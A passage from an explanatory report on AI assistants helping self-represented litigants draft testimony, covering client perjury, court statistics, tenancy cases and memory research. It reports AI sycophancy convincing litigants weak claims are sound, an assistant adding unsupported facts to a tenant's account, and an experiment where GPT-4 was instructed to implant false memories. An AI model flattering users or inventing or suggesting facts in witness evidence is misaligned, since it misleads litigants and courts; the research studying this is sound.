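Nobody can count how often lawyers talk clients out of lying, because those conversations are confidential. Robinson's conversation with Whiteside became public only because Whiteside challenged his conviction. Failures are easier to find, in disciplinary cases, but those cases are hardly a fair sample either.

Lawyers' answers to researchers and journalists suggest that they disagree about how to handle client perjury. In *The Perjurious Client Question*, MacCarthy and Mejia (1984) describe a training session at which someone put the question to about fifteen highly experienced American defence lawyers. Only two would look up, and they gave opposite answers. *The Truth, the Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth* reports a survey of 21 lawyers, judges and professors on ethical problems at trial, and concludes that whatever a lawyer decides to do, somebody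 will say "that's perfectly OK". In 2015 a columnist for *Canadian Lawyer* asked two senior Toronto litigators what they would do about a client who was clearly going to commit perjury. Both seemed uneasy, and neither cited their profession's published principles, under which a lawyer should seek the client's consent to inform the court and withdraw if the client doesn't give it.

These are small groups, and most of the evidence comes from criminal cases, where the defendant has a right to testify. MacCarthy and Mejia say civil lawyers can solve the problem more simply by not calling the witness. That works for a bystander whose testimony the lawyer doubts, but it is less useful in a custody dispute or an eviction, where the client may be the only person who can tell their side.

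Lawyers also influence testimony they believe is true. In *Litigation* (2021), the lawyer Kenneth Berman reported informally surveying dozens of experienced American litigators about a client whose truthful answer would damage the case. Most thought the lawyer could devise a better truthful answer and rehearse it with the client, while a minority considered it unethical to suggest any answer. Many recommended ways to lead the client to believe they had found the better answer themselves.

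English business judges made a related complaint that solicitors were writing long, argumentative witness statements that went through the correspondence and sounded little like the witness. This led to Practice Direction 57AC, which since 2021 has governed most witness statements for trial in the Business and Property Courts, where the larger commercial disputes go. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, describes the rules in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. A lawyer may draft the statement, but its content must not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said. The lawyer should avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answer, and must sign a certificate.

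The Council says, based on anecdotal evidence, that these courts have welcomed the change. The change does not cover ordinary small-claims, family or housing cases, but the reason for it matters there too. Solicitors' professional duties had stopped them from offering evidence they knew was false, but not from replacing the witness's words with their own.

### Three tenants with the same lie

Now suppose the tenant clearly remembers that the first call to the landlord was on 20 March. Saying 3 March would add more than two weeks to the claim. The tenant might have a lawyer, no help, or only an AI assistant.

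The tenant with a lawyer may admit the truth, and the lawyer then has to refuse to put 3 March in the statement. A good lawyer would also say that the weeks after 20 March are still worth claiming for. But the tenant may lie to the lawyer too. If no phone bill contradicts the date, the lawyer will probably include it in a clear, well-organised statement that makes the lie more presentable.

Nothing prevents the tenant with no help from writing "I rang him on 3 March" and signing it. But the tenant may not know what the landlord will ask, which documents matter, or that an earlier date is worth money.

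The tenant with the AI assistant can learn in a minute why the date matters. The assistant might refuse to help with a lie that the tenant has admitted, but it cannot withdraw from the case or warn the judge. The tenant can also open a new conversation and leave out the admission, whereas a client who wants a fresh start with a lawyer has to find a new one and usually pay them. If the tenant then rehearses the false date under mock cross-examination, they get help that even Freedman, who was unusually willing to tolerate client perjury, would have denied.

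A tenant who would otherwise have written alone had no lawyer to screen their testimony, so using AI does not remove that check. AI does give liars more help, but it gives honest tenants the same help, and these courts presumably see many more honest mistakes and badly told true stories than planned lies. The lack of a lawyer's check is therefore a weak objection to these tenants using AI, though the help itself may still do harm.

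The comparison changes if the assistant drew the tenant away from a lawyer. That tenant has lost the lawyer's advice and every check from the first interview onwards. About half of the Canadian survey's respondents had used AI, but that figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have found a lawyer. English judicial guidance, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, says chatbots may be the only source of advice some litigants have. That seems likely in a dispute over a deposit of a few hundred pounds. The loss is easier to imagine for a parent who could have paid for an hour with a family solicitor, or a tenant who decides not to see the free adviser at court. Five minutes with that adviser would not replace all of a lawyer's checks, but it may be enough for the adviser to ask whether the tenant has any evidence.

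### Did bad writing give liars away?

The comparison may favor AI too much, because a tenant who invents a story without help may write a confused statement, and a judge may notice. If an assistant tidies the statement, the judge loses that sign of a false story.

This assumes that liars write worse than honest people do. But a person's schooling, first language and state of mind affect their writing whether or not they are telling the truth. A judge who treats clumsy writing as a sign of lying will disbelieve many honest people, who benefit when an assistant fixes their prose. In *Nix*, Whiteside changed his story late, his companions contradicted it, and there was no gun. None of these signs of the lie involved writing style. Judges rarely saw clumsy writing from represented parties anyway, because lawyers wrote their statements.

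The argument is stronger when the confusion is about facts. Suppose the tenant writes that they rang from the flat on 3 March and, two paragraphs later, that they were away until the 5th. The contradiction is evidence that the date is wrong. An assistant asked to make the statement consistent might delete the trip or say the tenant rang from a mobile phone. A lawyer would also want to resolve the contradiction, but would have to ask the tenant which version was true. Losing the contradiction matters most when the judge decides on paper, because in a hearing a question about where the tenant was that week may bring it out again.

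### The checks that remain

When a litigant has no lawyer, the first remaining check is the oath or statement of truth. It is free and applies to everyone, and it probably makes some people reread what they are about to sign. It works less well on people who have already persuaded themselves that a false account is true, or who assume the assistant got the details right.

The threat of punishment for false testimony is weak. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges over evidence in an ordinary civil case, though the proportion of lies they prosecute is unknown because nobody knows how many witnesses lie. They have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false, and a tenant can say that a wrong date was an honest mistake or that the software put it there. In England, an opponent needs permission to bring contempt proceedings over a false statement, and the proceedings could easily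 cost more than the claim is worth.

Losing the case is a more realistic penalty, but only if someone catches the lie. Justice Blackmun pointed out in *Nix* that if the jury had caught Whiteside lying about the gun, it might also have disbelieved him about premeditation and convicted him of first-degree murder. A tenant caught inventing one phone call may likewise lose the judge's trust on everything else.

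Exposing false testimony often falls to the opponent. Gillers repeats a prosecutor's reaction to the prospect of a lying defendant: "Do me a favor. Let him try it." A landlord without a lawyer has less reason to be so confident. The landlord does have an advantage over a professional who was not there, because the landlord knows whether the phone rang on 3 March and may have records to prove it. But the landlord may not be able to show through questions that an answer is false, and a small-claims hearing in New South Wales ordinarily gives the landlord no chance to ask them.

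The judge's own questions may therefore be the best remaining check on false testimony. The Civil Justice Council notes that judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties, but know they have no such assurance with legal submissions from unrepresented parties. The same caution makes sense for testimony. A question like "How do you know it was the 3rd?" takes a few seconds to ask and is hard to answer well without a memory or a document. An English small-claims judge, who may question every witness first, is well placed to ask it. A judge with ten minutes for an eviction has less opportunity, and a judge who decides on the papers, without a hearing, has none.

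The check is also fragile when only one side is present, as in an application for an emergency restraining order. Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer at such a hearing to tell the judge every material fact the lawyer knows, including those that hurt the client. It does not bind a person applying without a lawyer, though other law may require them to be frank. No opponent is there to object, so the judge has to discover any errors in the applicant's written statement by asking questions.

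## What do people without lawyers gain from AI help?

A party with a good case can lose by explaining it badly, and many people in small-claims, family and housing courts have nobody to help them explain it. An AI assistant can ask for missing dates, put events in order and point out which of them matter to the claim. There are strong signs that AI is helping more people start cases, at least in American federal courts, but few signs so far that it helps them win.

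### How many people have no lawyer

Going without a lawyer is now common in family courts. In 65% of the active Canadian cases covered by Statistics Canada's *Family law cases in civil courts, 2024/2025* (2026), at least one respondent (the person answering the application) represented themselves at some point, and no respondent ever had a lawyer. The figure for applicants, who start the case, was 33%. The 65% describes only respondents, although Mach gives it as the share of cases with a self-represented party on either side. It also comes from four provinces, and respondent information was available in only 41% of cases, so the true share could be rather different.

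In England and Wales, neither side had a lawyer in 49% of private family cases in the first three months of 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Slight improvement in public family law resolution* (2026). Private cases are disputes between family members, usually separated parents. Both sides had lawyers in only 13% of private cases that quarter, according to Today's Family Lawyer. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, pointed out that these cases regularly involve allegations of domestic abuse.

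In housing and small-claims courts, often only one side has a lawyer. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, which campaigns for free lawyers in American civil cases, estimates that about 4% of tenants facing eviction have one, compared with 83% of landlords. The National Center for State Courts found in *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (2015) that lawyers represented 76% of small-claims plaintiffs, even though these courts exist largely for people who can't afford a lawyer. Many of those plaintiffs were probably collecting debts.

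In the Canadian family figures and the American eviction figures, the person responding to a case is much more likely to lack a lawyer than the person who brought it. The person responding did not choose to be in court and may have only a few weeks to prepare.

### Why a true account can fail

In the 1980s the anthropologist William O'Barr and the law professor John Conley recorded hearings in American small-claims courts, where people could mostly tell their stories without interference from lawyers or rules of evidence. In *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives* (1985), they suggested that this freedom helped to explain why people liked these courts. But the stories often lacked what judges needed to apply the law. Judges were used to hearing a claim about who was responsible, followed by supporting facts. Litigants tended to describe what had happened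 and leave the judge to work out who was to blame.

Conley and O'Barr developed this idea further in *Rules versus Relationships* (1990). Some litigants gave rule-oriented accounts, which focused on an agreement or duty, a breach and a loss. Others gave relational accounts, which focused on how the parties had treated each other over the years and what a decent person would have done. Courts tended to treat relational accounts as full of irrelevant detail. Conley and O'Barr linked the rule-oriented style to experience of business and the law, which poorer litigants are less likely to have. Judges also varied, and some acted more like mediators than officials applying rules.

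The tenant with the leaking ceiling might tell the judge, "I was there six years and never missed a month. I took in his mother's parcels when she was ill. Then the ceiling started coming in and he wouldn't even pick up the phone." This may all be true, and it explains why the tenant is angry, but the judge needs to know when the landlord learned of the leak, how long he took to fix it, and what the delay cost. The complaint about the phone is the most useful part because it implies that the tenant rang, but it comes last and has no date.

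If a litigant leaves out a date that matters, a judge with time can ask for it. In a ten-minute eviction hearing, or a case decided on paper, the judge may never learn the date and may reject a good claim without doubting the person who made it.

These studies are about forty years old and cover only a few American courts. Still, people who work in such courts today seem to face the same problem, as Shelter's duty adviser did with the client in tears.

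### What an assistant can add

Much of the work of turning a relational account into one a court can use is asking questions. For a tenant's repair claim, these might include when the tenant first rang the landlord, whether he answered, what the water damaged, and what it cost to replace. An assistant that knows roughly what such a claim requires can ask these questions, and the tenant supplies the answers.

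In *In With the Old*, Lauritsen and Westermann (2025) suggest adding this kind of questioning to a free online service for people in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence. The service takes them through a very detailed questionnaire. Halfway through, they reach an empty box for a long account of what happened, with little help in writing one. The proposed addition is a button that opens a chat. The software would check which language the person prefers, use the answers already given, ask about whatever was missing, and then show a draft and ask whether it was accurate and complete. In some cases a legal aid lawyer could review the draft with the person.

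Such a tool could help several groups who struggle to fill in an empty box. Someone with limited English could give a full account in their first language, rather than the three short sentences they might have managed in English. A person who can't type easily could dictate, and a person who has trouble with long documents could answer one question at a time. Someone describing abuse could begin with the worst night, stop when it became too much, and return the next day, and the software could put the events in date order afterwards.

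These groups also face particular risks. A person who needs a translation may be unable to check the English version they sign. Lauritsen and Westermann are more worried about quality when the user works in another language. They also expect critics to call the tool unauthorised legal practice, or even "coaching the witness", and say the court and the other side should know that the litigant had AI help.

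A trained adviser could do all of this better, but advisers are scarce. Stanford Law School's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters* describes a legal aid organisation with only a handful of staff to handle more than 100 hotline calls a day from tenants. The prototype drafts letters for tenants with disabilities, such as a request that a landlord allow a service animal in a building that bans pets. These letters have to set out some of the same facts as testimony would, although they are not testimony themselves.

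#### An experiment with fifteen flawed texts

Lauritsen and Westermann also tested whether a model could find and fix gaps in what ordinary people write. They used a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, and invented three tasks: a tenant's account of a problem in an apartment, a sales contract, and an employment contract based on a template. For each task, they wrote a list of requirements and five flawed texts. Most left out something necessary, such as the date the tenant contacted the landlord.

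In the experiment, the model first compared a text with the requirements and asked about whatever was missing. The researchers then answered, and the model used their answers to write a corrected version.

The tenant's account is the task closest to testimony, and the model did best on it. The model's questions covered every missing element in all five texts, and all five corrected versions met the requirements. On the sale contract, it succeeded four times out of five on both measures. On the employment contract, it asked the right questions but usually changed wording it should have left alone, so only one of the five corrected versions followed the instructions.

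The researchers had told the model to ask only about the listed requirements, but its questions also covered how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had replied. These are good questions for a witness statement, and a judge would probably ask them too, although Lauritsen and Westermann count them as a sign that the model is hard to control.

The corrected texts are more worrying. One tenant had written only that a water leak ruined their computer. The model described the computer as "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and added that the damage had caused financial loss and significant inconvenience. The researchers recorded no made-up facts in any of the fifteen texts, because they counted only entirely new facts and allowed details that seemed to follow from what the tenant had said. Financial loss arguably follows from a ruined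 computer, but professional use does not, and a tenant who signed that sentence might have to explain to a judge what work they did on the computer.

The study was small, and the researchers wrote the flawed texts, answered the questions and marked the results themselves. They could always supply an answer, whereas a real tenant may not remember the date. Still, the study shows that a model can identify what an account lacks, which O'Barr and Conley's litigants found hard. Judges have seen some benefit in practice. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, told Mach that many filings from people without lawyers are now clearer and better organised, and called this "not a trivial benefit" for litigants or judges.

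### More people are reaching court

The largest studies of results come from American federal courts, which hear few of the disputes ordinary people have with landlords or former partners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 financial year, excluding prisoners' cases. The share with a self-represented party stayed at around 11% until 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490.

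Almost all the growth came from people bringing claims. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from about 19,700 a year to 39,167, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If other courts follow the same pattern, AI is doing more to bring people to court than to help people who have been sued, such as tenants facing eviction.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. Their evidence is that the increase came after twenty stable years, appeared in nearly every state, and was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where a plaintiff mainly has to write down what happened. It was almost absent from complex areas such as patent cases. They also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a federal case,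 through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote some of these complaints.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise could have other causes, including household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that enforced people's rights. Debt is a poor explanation because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued, and self-represented defendants did not increase. The agencies' retreat is more plausible, since it could leave people to bring their own claims, but it began in 2025, and the self-represented share had already risen by three percentage points in the year to September 2024. The response also doubts the detection software, which researchers had not tested on legal documents. The software raised only one false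 alarm among 800 older complaints, which partly answers that doubt, although it may still miss AI text that somebody has reworded. AI probably explains much of the rise, but nobody has measured how much.

#### Did they do better?

Shah and Levy looked at the results of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Before AI tools became common, judges dismissed about 60% of these cases, the self-represented party clearly lost 19%, and about 20% settled. Afterwards, judges dismissed 63%, the self-represented party lost 13%, and 23% settled. The self-represented party won outright in less than 1% of cases throughout.

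Shah and Levy see little change in case outcomes. In its response, Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement, because people lost less often and settled more often. But dismissal is also usually bad for the person who brought the case, and dismissals and losses together fell only from about 79% to 76%. The data also do not show what anyone received in a settlement.

The number of settlements changed much more than the rate, rising from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900 because there were more cases. Some of these litigants may have had good claims they could not have filed before, and AI would have made a real difference for them even if the average result stayed the same.

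Cohen-Sasson (2026), a separate study titled *The New Pro Se* that also circulates as *Artificial Access to Justice*, reaches a less encouraging result than Shah and Levy. Both studies use the Federal Judicial Center's database of cases, so the similar rise in their results is unsurprising. Cohen-Sasson puts the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff at 11.33% before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. The 16.94% is an average over nearly three years, while Shah and Levy's 16.8% is for 2025 alone. Cohen-Sasson's figure had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 financial year.

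Cohen-Sasson then compared complaints that looked AI-written with complaints that didn't. The test for AI writing combined three features: sentences of similar length, words common in AI prose, and a varied vocabulary. It cannot prove that any particular person used AI. Among complaints not written on a court form, those flagged as AI-like had a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.40 for the rest. But of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered.

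The win rates in this study were 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the others. They are higher than Shah and Levy's because Cohen-Sasson counted only cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side. Only 47 flagged cases did, so the 6.4% represents three wins, too few to show whether AI helped or hurt.

Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons for the extra dismissals, but the data don't show which of them apply. AI may add legal polish without the specific facts that make a claim plausible. It may make filing so easy that people bring weaker cases. Or it may be sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily and convincing them that a poor claim is a good one. If the first reason is right, these plaintiffs lacked something closer to good testimony than to good legal argument.

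The study also found that about 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints, so the rise does not come only from habitual litigants. But the people with the least money do not seem to have gained the most. People with flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to have a fee waiver, which courts grant to those who can't afford the filing fee, and the share of all self-represented plaintiffs with waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

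None of this evidence covers state and local courts, where most people represent themselves and which handle over 90% of American civil cases. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in these courts, because federal courts charge higher fees and demand more from a complaint, but they have yet to test this. Their results also come from cases that ended within six months, few of which would have reached a trial with witnesses. The studies can show whether AI helps people get their cases into court, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps a judge believe them.

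### What a lawyer adds beyond the documents

Better evidence on legal help comes from housing courts, where researchers have assigned help at random. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (Carroll Seron and colleagues, 2001) compared low-income tenants who were offered a lawyer with similar tenants who were not. Courts gave final judgment against 22% of the tenants with lawyers and 51% of those without. Tenants with lawyers were also more likely to get agreements that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent.

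A later trial is closer to the question about AI, because every tenant in it had some help with documents. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy studied 129 eviction cases in a Massachusetts district court. All the tenants could attend a session where lawyers explained the process and helped them fill in court forms. The researchers then randomly offered some of them full representation. About two thirds of the tenants who received this offer kept their homes, compared with about one third of those who had only the session. They also gained the equivalent of 9.4 months' rent on average, while the others gained 1.9.

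So completed forms were not enough in that court. A lawyer can notice a defence the tenant never mentioned, negotiate with the landlord's lawyer in the corridor, and object to errors at the hearing. An AI assistant may now help more than the session did, because the tenant can ask it questions at every stage. It may also notice the defence, but it still can't negotiate in the corridor or speak in court.

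The same researchers ran another trial in a Massachusetts housing court, comparing an offer of full representation with a referral to a scheme in which lawyers help tenants on the day of the hearing. They found no statistically significant difference in who kept their home or in the money involved. The courts, the lawyers and the ways of finding clients all differed between the two trials, so it is hard to say why full representation mattered in only one. Limited help may help a lot if it comes at the right moment from someone at the courthouse.

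Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of AI help, in which researchers randomly give some self-represented litigants an assistant and follow their cases to the end. Without one, it is hard to tell whether AI help changed the result of a case or whether the litigant would have won or lost anyway.

### Two tenants

Two cases show how differently AI help can turn out, though individual cases cannot replace a controlled trial. NBC News's *These people ditched lawyers for ChatGPT in court* describes Lynn White, who faced eviction from a trailer park in Long Beach, California. White first had a lawyer from a tenants' network and lost before a jury. She then appealed without a lawyer, using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. She believed that local Covid rules had allowed her to defer her rent for 12 months.

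The software helped White look for errors in the judge's procedural decisions, research the law and draft her responses. After several months she overturned the eviction and avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. White says she could never have won without AI. She had also taken a class that taught self-represented litigants how to write prompts and check the answers. A lawyer at the charity Public Counsel had helped create the class.

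The AI helped White with legal argument, not testimony. Appeals usually review what happened at the trial and whether the judge applied the law correctly, so appellants rarely give new evidence. White's success is a good example of what AI can do for someone with a specific legal point and some training, but it does not show that an assistant can improve a witness's account.

The other tenant lived in rural New Zealand and claimed NZ$40,000 from the property managers, mainly alleging that the acidity of the water made it unsafe to drink. She also alleged a retaliatory notice, disturbance of her quiet enjoyment of the property, and a four-week delay in repairing a clothes dryer. According to the managing company's own account, Property Brokers' *Putting the AI in Complaints* (2026), her documents totalled 215 pages, including a 101-page report. After two hearings, the Tenancy Tribunal awarded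 her NZ$80 for the inconvenience of the dryer.

The 215 pages include the 101-page report, but some readers have added the two to get 316, probably because The Lawyer Mag's *Influx of AI-generated submissions drives rollout of new use guidance* mentions them as if they were separate. The evidence that the tenant used AI is indirect, because the company inferred it from the claim's length, structure and language, and as the opponent it had reason to be annoyed. But its general manager, David Faulkner, says several large claims have arrived in the same format.

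If Faulkner is right, the assistant lengthened the claim without strengthening it. The complaint about the dryer was true and simple, and one page about it might have earned the same NZ$80. The tenant seems to have needed somebody to tell her that the rest was unlikely to succeed. In the Otago Daily Times' *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants*, Faulkner said that people with a grievance would once probably have talked to a tenants' union or an advocate first. Sarina Gibbon, who runs the advice business Tenancy Advisory, told the newspaper that it helps if AI allows more people to apply. But in The Lawyer Mag she described applicants who expect a huge payout and are "incredibly let down" by what they get.

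Neither tenant is typical, since most of the nearly 30,000 applications the Tenancy Tribunal received in a year had no obvious AI component. The tribunal's spokesperson said some apparently AI-generated material had made claims much longer and more complex, but some was "concise and relevant" and helped the tribunal understand the issues.

### Who pays for longer cases

The New Zealand managers had to answer everything in the 215 pages, regardless of its merit. They called expert witnesses, gathered proof that they had complied with the rules and prepared a detailed timeline. Property Brokers describes the strain on its staff, and on owners who waited months to learn whether they would face a large bill. It also points out that a landlord managing one property alone would have found the case much harder.

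AI help can create work for landlords before anyone goes to court. Ernie Capener, a housing officer in Wales, writes in *AI-generated complaints are arriving, and we are not prepared* (2026) that tenants can produce in minutes a complaint that used to take an afternoon with a solicitor. Capener thinks tenants are right to use the tools, and that landlords must answer the content of a complaint whoever wrote it. But housing associations have not hired more people to answer these complaints.

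Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry is the court's record of a document, order or hearing. Part of the increase came from more cases, and part from more entries per case, which rose from an average of 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so people without lawyers are not the only ones filing more. Georgetown Law's response calls it unfair to single out self-represented litigants as a burden when companies are also using AI to bring debt claims in bulk.

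In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy described a trade-off in which more people can get into court but may have to wait longer. Federal cases have not slowed down so far, but delays would matter to other litigants without lawyers, including tenants waiting for an urgent repair.

A small number of litigants can create a great deal of this work. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a man named Sauve who used ChatGPT and Claude to bring a new federal complaint and submit 50 other filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Paquette has seen something similar in Quebec, where people whom a court has already found vexatious for repeatedly bringing hopeless cases now send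 longer and more sophisticated requests to start new ones.

Steven Hinkley, the Alberta judge, told Mach that it has been harder to get people without lawyers to give up bad arguments since AI tools spread. He suspects that chatbots have been telling them their arguments are sound. Litigants who persist with such arguments may have to pay costs. Australia's Fair Work Commission took the unusual step of ordering a former Aldi worker to pay A$1,230 in costs, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. He had relied on AI-generated arguments for an unfair dismissal claim that he should have realised would fail.

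In family courts, the other party often has no lawyer either. When neither parent has one, a long affidavit that one generates in an evening may take the other a week to answer, between work and childcare. The second parent may well use an AI assistant to read it and write the reply, and the judge will then have two long affidavits to read.

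## Can an AI conversation change what a witness remembers?

An AI conversation can change what people later report having seen. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to mislead people, and there is much less evidence on ordinary AI assistants. A chatbot that asks neutral questions soon after an event can help people remember more of it. For a self-represented litigant, much seems to depend on when the conversation happens and who first mentions each detail.

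### The misinformation effect

People who hear or read a misleading detail after an event may later remember it as part of the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. The usual explanation is that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it and fill the gaps with things they have since heard or assumed.

The wording of a question can be enough to change what a witness remembers. In a 1974 experiment described in *Visual memory*, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. People guessed 32 miles per hour on average if the question said that the cars "contacted" each other, 34 if they "hit" and 41 if they "smashed". The speeds alone are weak evidence of a changed memory, because someone with no clear idea of the speed may base a guess on the verb. But the wording also affected the details people reported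 a week later.

Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested a similar doubt by repeating another of Loftus's experiments online. People watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, then read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which described the wrong traffic sign. The misled people picked the right sign less often. The researchers then offered four possible answers instead of two and had people bet points on their choice, so that nobody gained by repeating what the researchers seemed to want. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Some people in such experiments probably go along with a suggested detail they don't remember seeing, and a witness like that might give it up under questioning.

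### A chatbot with instructions to mislead

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) added AI to this kind of experiment. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, then randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group got no misleading questions. The second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

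The third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. The fourth group's chatbot ran on GPT-4 and also commented on each answer. The researchers told it to confirm the false details and often to elaborate on them. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant doubted that any did, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one.

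Everyone then answered questions about the video, and most did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of people, but it is an average of 1.82 false details out of five. The scripted chatbot did not lead to significantly more false details than the survey, so the GPT-4 chatbot's confirming comments seem to have mattered more than the chat format. The GPT-4 chatbot's effect had not faded after a week. But by then the first group remembered more false details than before, possibly because the test itself had asked them about things like a tattoo. The GPT-4 group therefore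 went from having more than three times as many false details as the first group to less than twice as many.

Chan and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the first group. Part of this difference comes from how they calculated confidence. Confidence in any false memory scored at least 1 out of 3, yet the first group averaged 0.475, so the averages must include zeros for people who had no false memories.

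This early result shows what a chatbot can do when it is designed to mislead. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and a litigant has less reason to defer to it than to a chatbot presented as holding police records.

The same laboratory followed this up in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which 180 people read a news article and then read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot or did neither. The summaries and chatbots were either honest or misleading. The misleading chatbot caused the most false recollections, more than the honest one, so the effect didn't come simply from discussing the article with an AI. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who talked to the misleading chatbot also had the least confidence in what they recalled,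 which doesn't fit well with the earlier study's result. Each group had only 36 people, and they were remembering an article rather than an event.

AI-altered pictures may have a similar effect. In another experiment listed by the MIT Media Lab, AI-generated videos based on AI-edited images roughly doubled people's false memories of the original images. A tenant who asks AI to sharpen a dark photograph of the ceiling might want to keep looking at the original.

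### Writing a statement with an ordinary assistant

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to what litigants do. They showed 28 people a 36-second video of a confusing incident in a convenience store and asked them to write a witness statement with GPT-4, an older model. Thirteen people used GPT-4 in its ordinary form. The other fifteen used a version instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, so it would ask "What color was the vehicle?" but never "Was the vehicle red?"

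An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video. The two groups did equally well, with average scores of 24.23 with the ordinary assistant and 24.20 with the one that followed the protocol. There was no group without AI, so the scores don't show whether either assistant improved or damaged people's memories.

The groups did differ in how well people could judge their own memories. With the protocol, people who felt they had a clear picture of the incident tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). With the ordinary assistant, people who felt they had a clear picture tended to believe that GPT-4's text was accurate (0.66), but they did not tend to score higher. The groups were so small that these patterns could be due to chance. If they hold up, a judge would have less reason to trust a litigant who sounds sure after drafting with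 an ordinary assistant.

The ordinary assistant also asked some leading questions. One participant, asked whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout, found such prompts helpful for noticing things they had ignored, but a question like this can also lead a witness to remember an accomplice who wasn't there. In Chan's experiment, leading questions in a plain survey alone doubled the share of false details people accepted. A tenant could have the same problem if an assistant asks, "Did the landlord sound annoyed when you rang on the 3rd?" before establishing that there was a call that day.

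People noticed when GPT-4 added sounds, because the video was silent. They were much less sure how many people were in the video or what colour clothes those people wore, and tended to blame their own memory if the text seemed wrong. One said of details GPT-4 might have added, "because I wasn't too sure, I just didn't know how to correct it". Similarly, a tenant would notice an invented flood in their statement but could miss that "early March" had become "3 March".

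Checking AI-generated text for errors may help protect a witness's memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it. Errors in the report damaged people's memory of the incident. Actively checking for errors largely reduced the damage, as did watching police camera footage. The participants had only read about the incident, and litigants may find it easier to spot errors about events they lived through. But litigants seldom have footage to check against.

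#### Forgetting who supplied the detail

A litigant may also forget which parts of a statement came from the assistant. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, they had to say whether each idea and sentence had come from them or the chatbot.

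People did worst when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. Compared with doing everything themselves, their odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 86% lower when the idea was theirs but they had written the sentence with AI, and 95% lower when the idea came from AI but the sentence was their own. The drop in accuracy is smaller than the drop in odds. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 56% of the time after an 86% drop in odds. People also overestimated how well they had done.

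Remembering who thought of an idea is different from remembering an event, but most litigants who draft with AI will mix its words with their own. If a judge asks a month later whether the litigant remembered a date or the software suggested it, the litigant may answer honestly but incorrectly.

### When the assistant keeps agreeing

An assistant can also make people more certain of something without adding any false details. A sycophantic one can do this by choosing what to mention.

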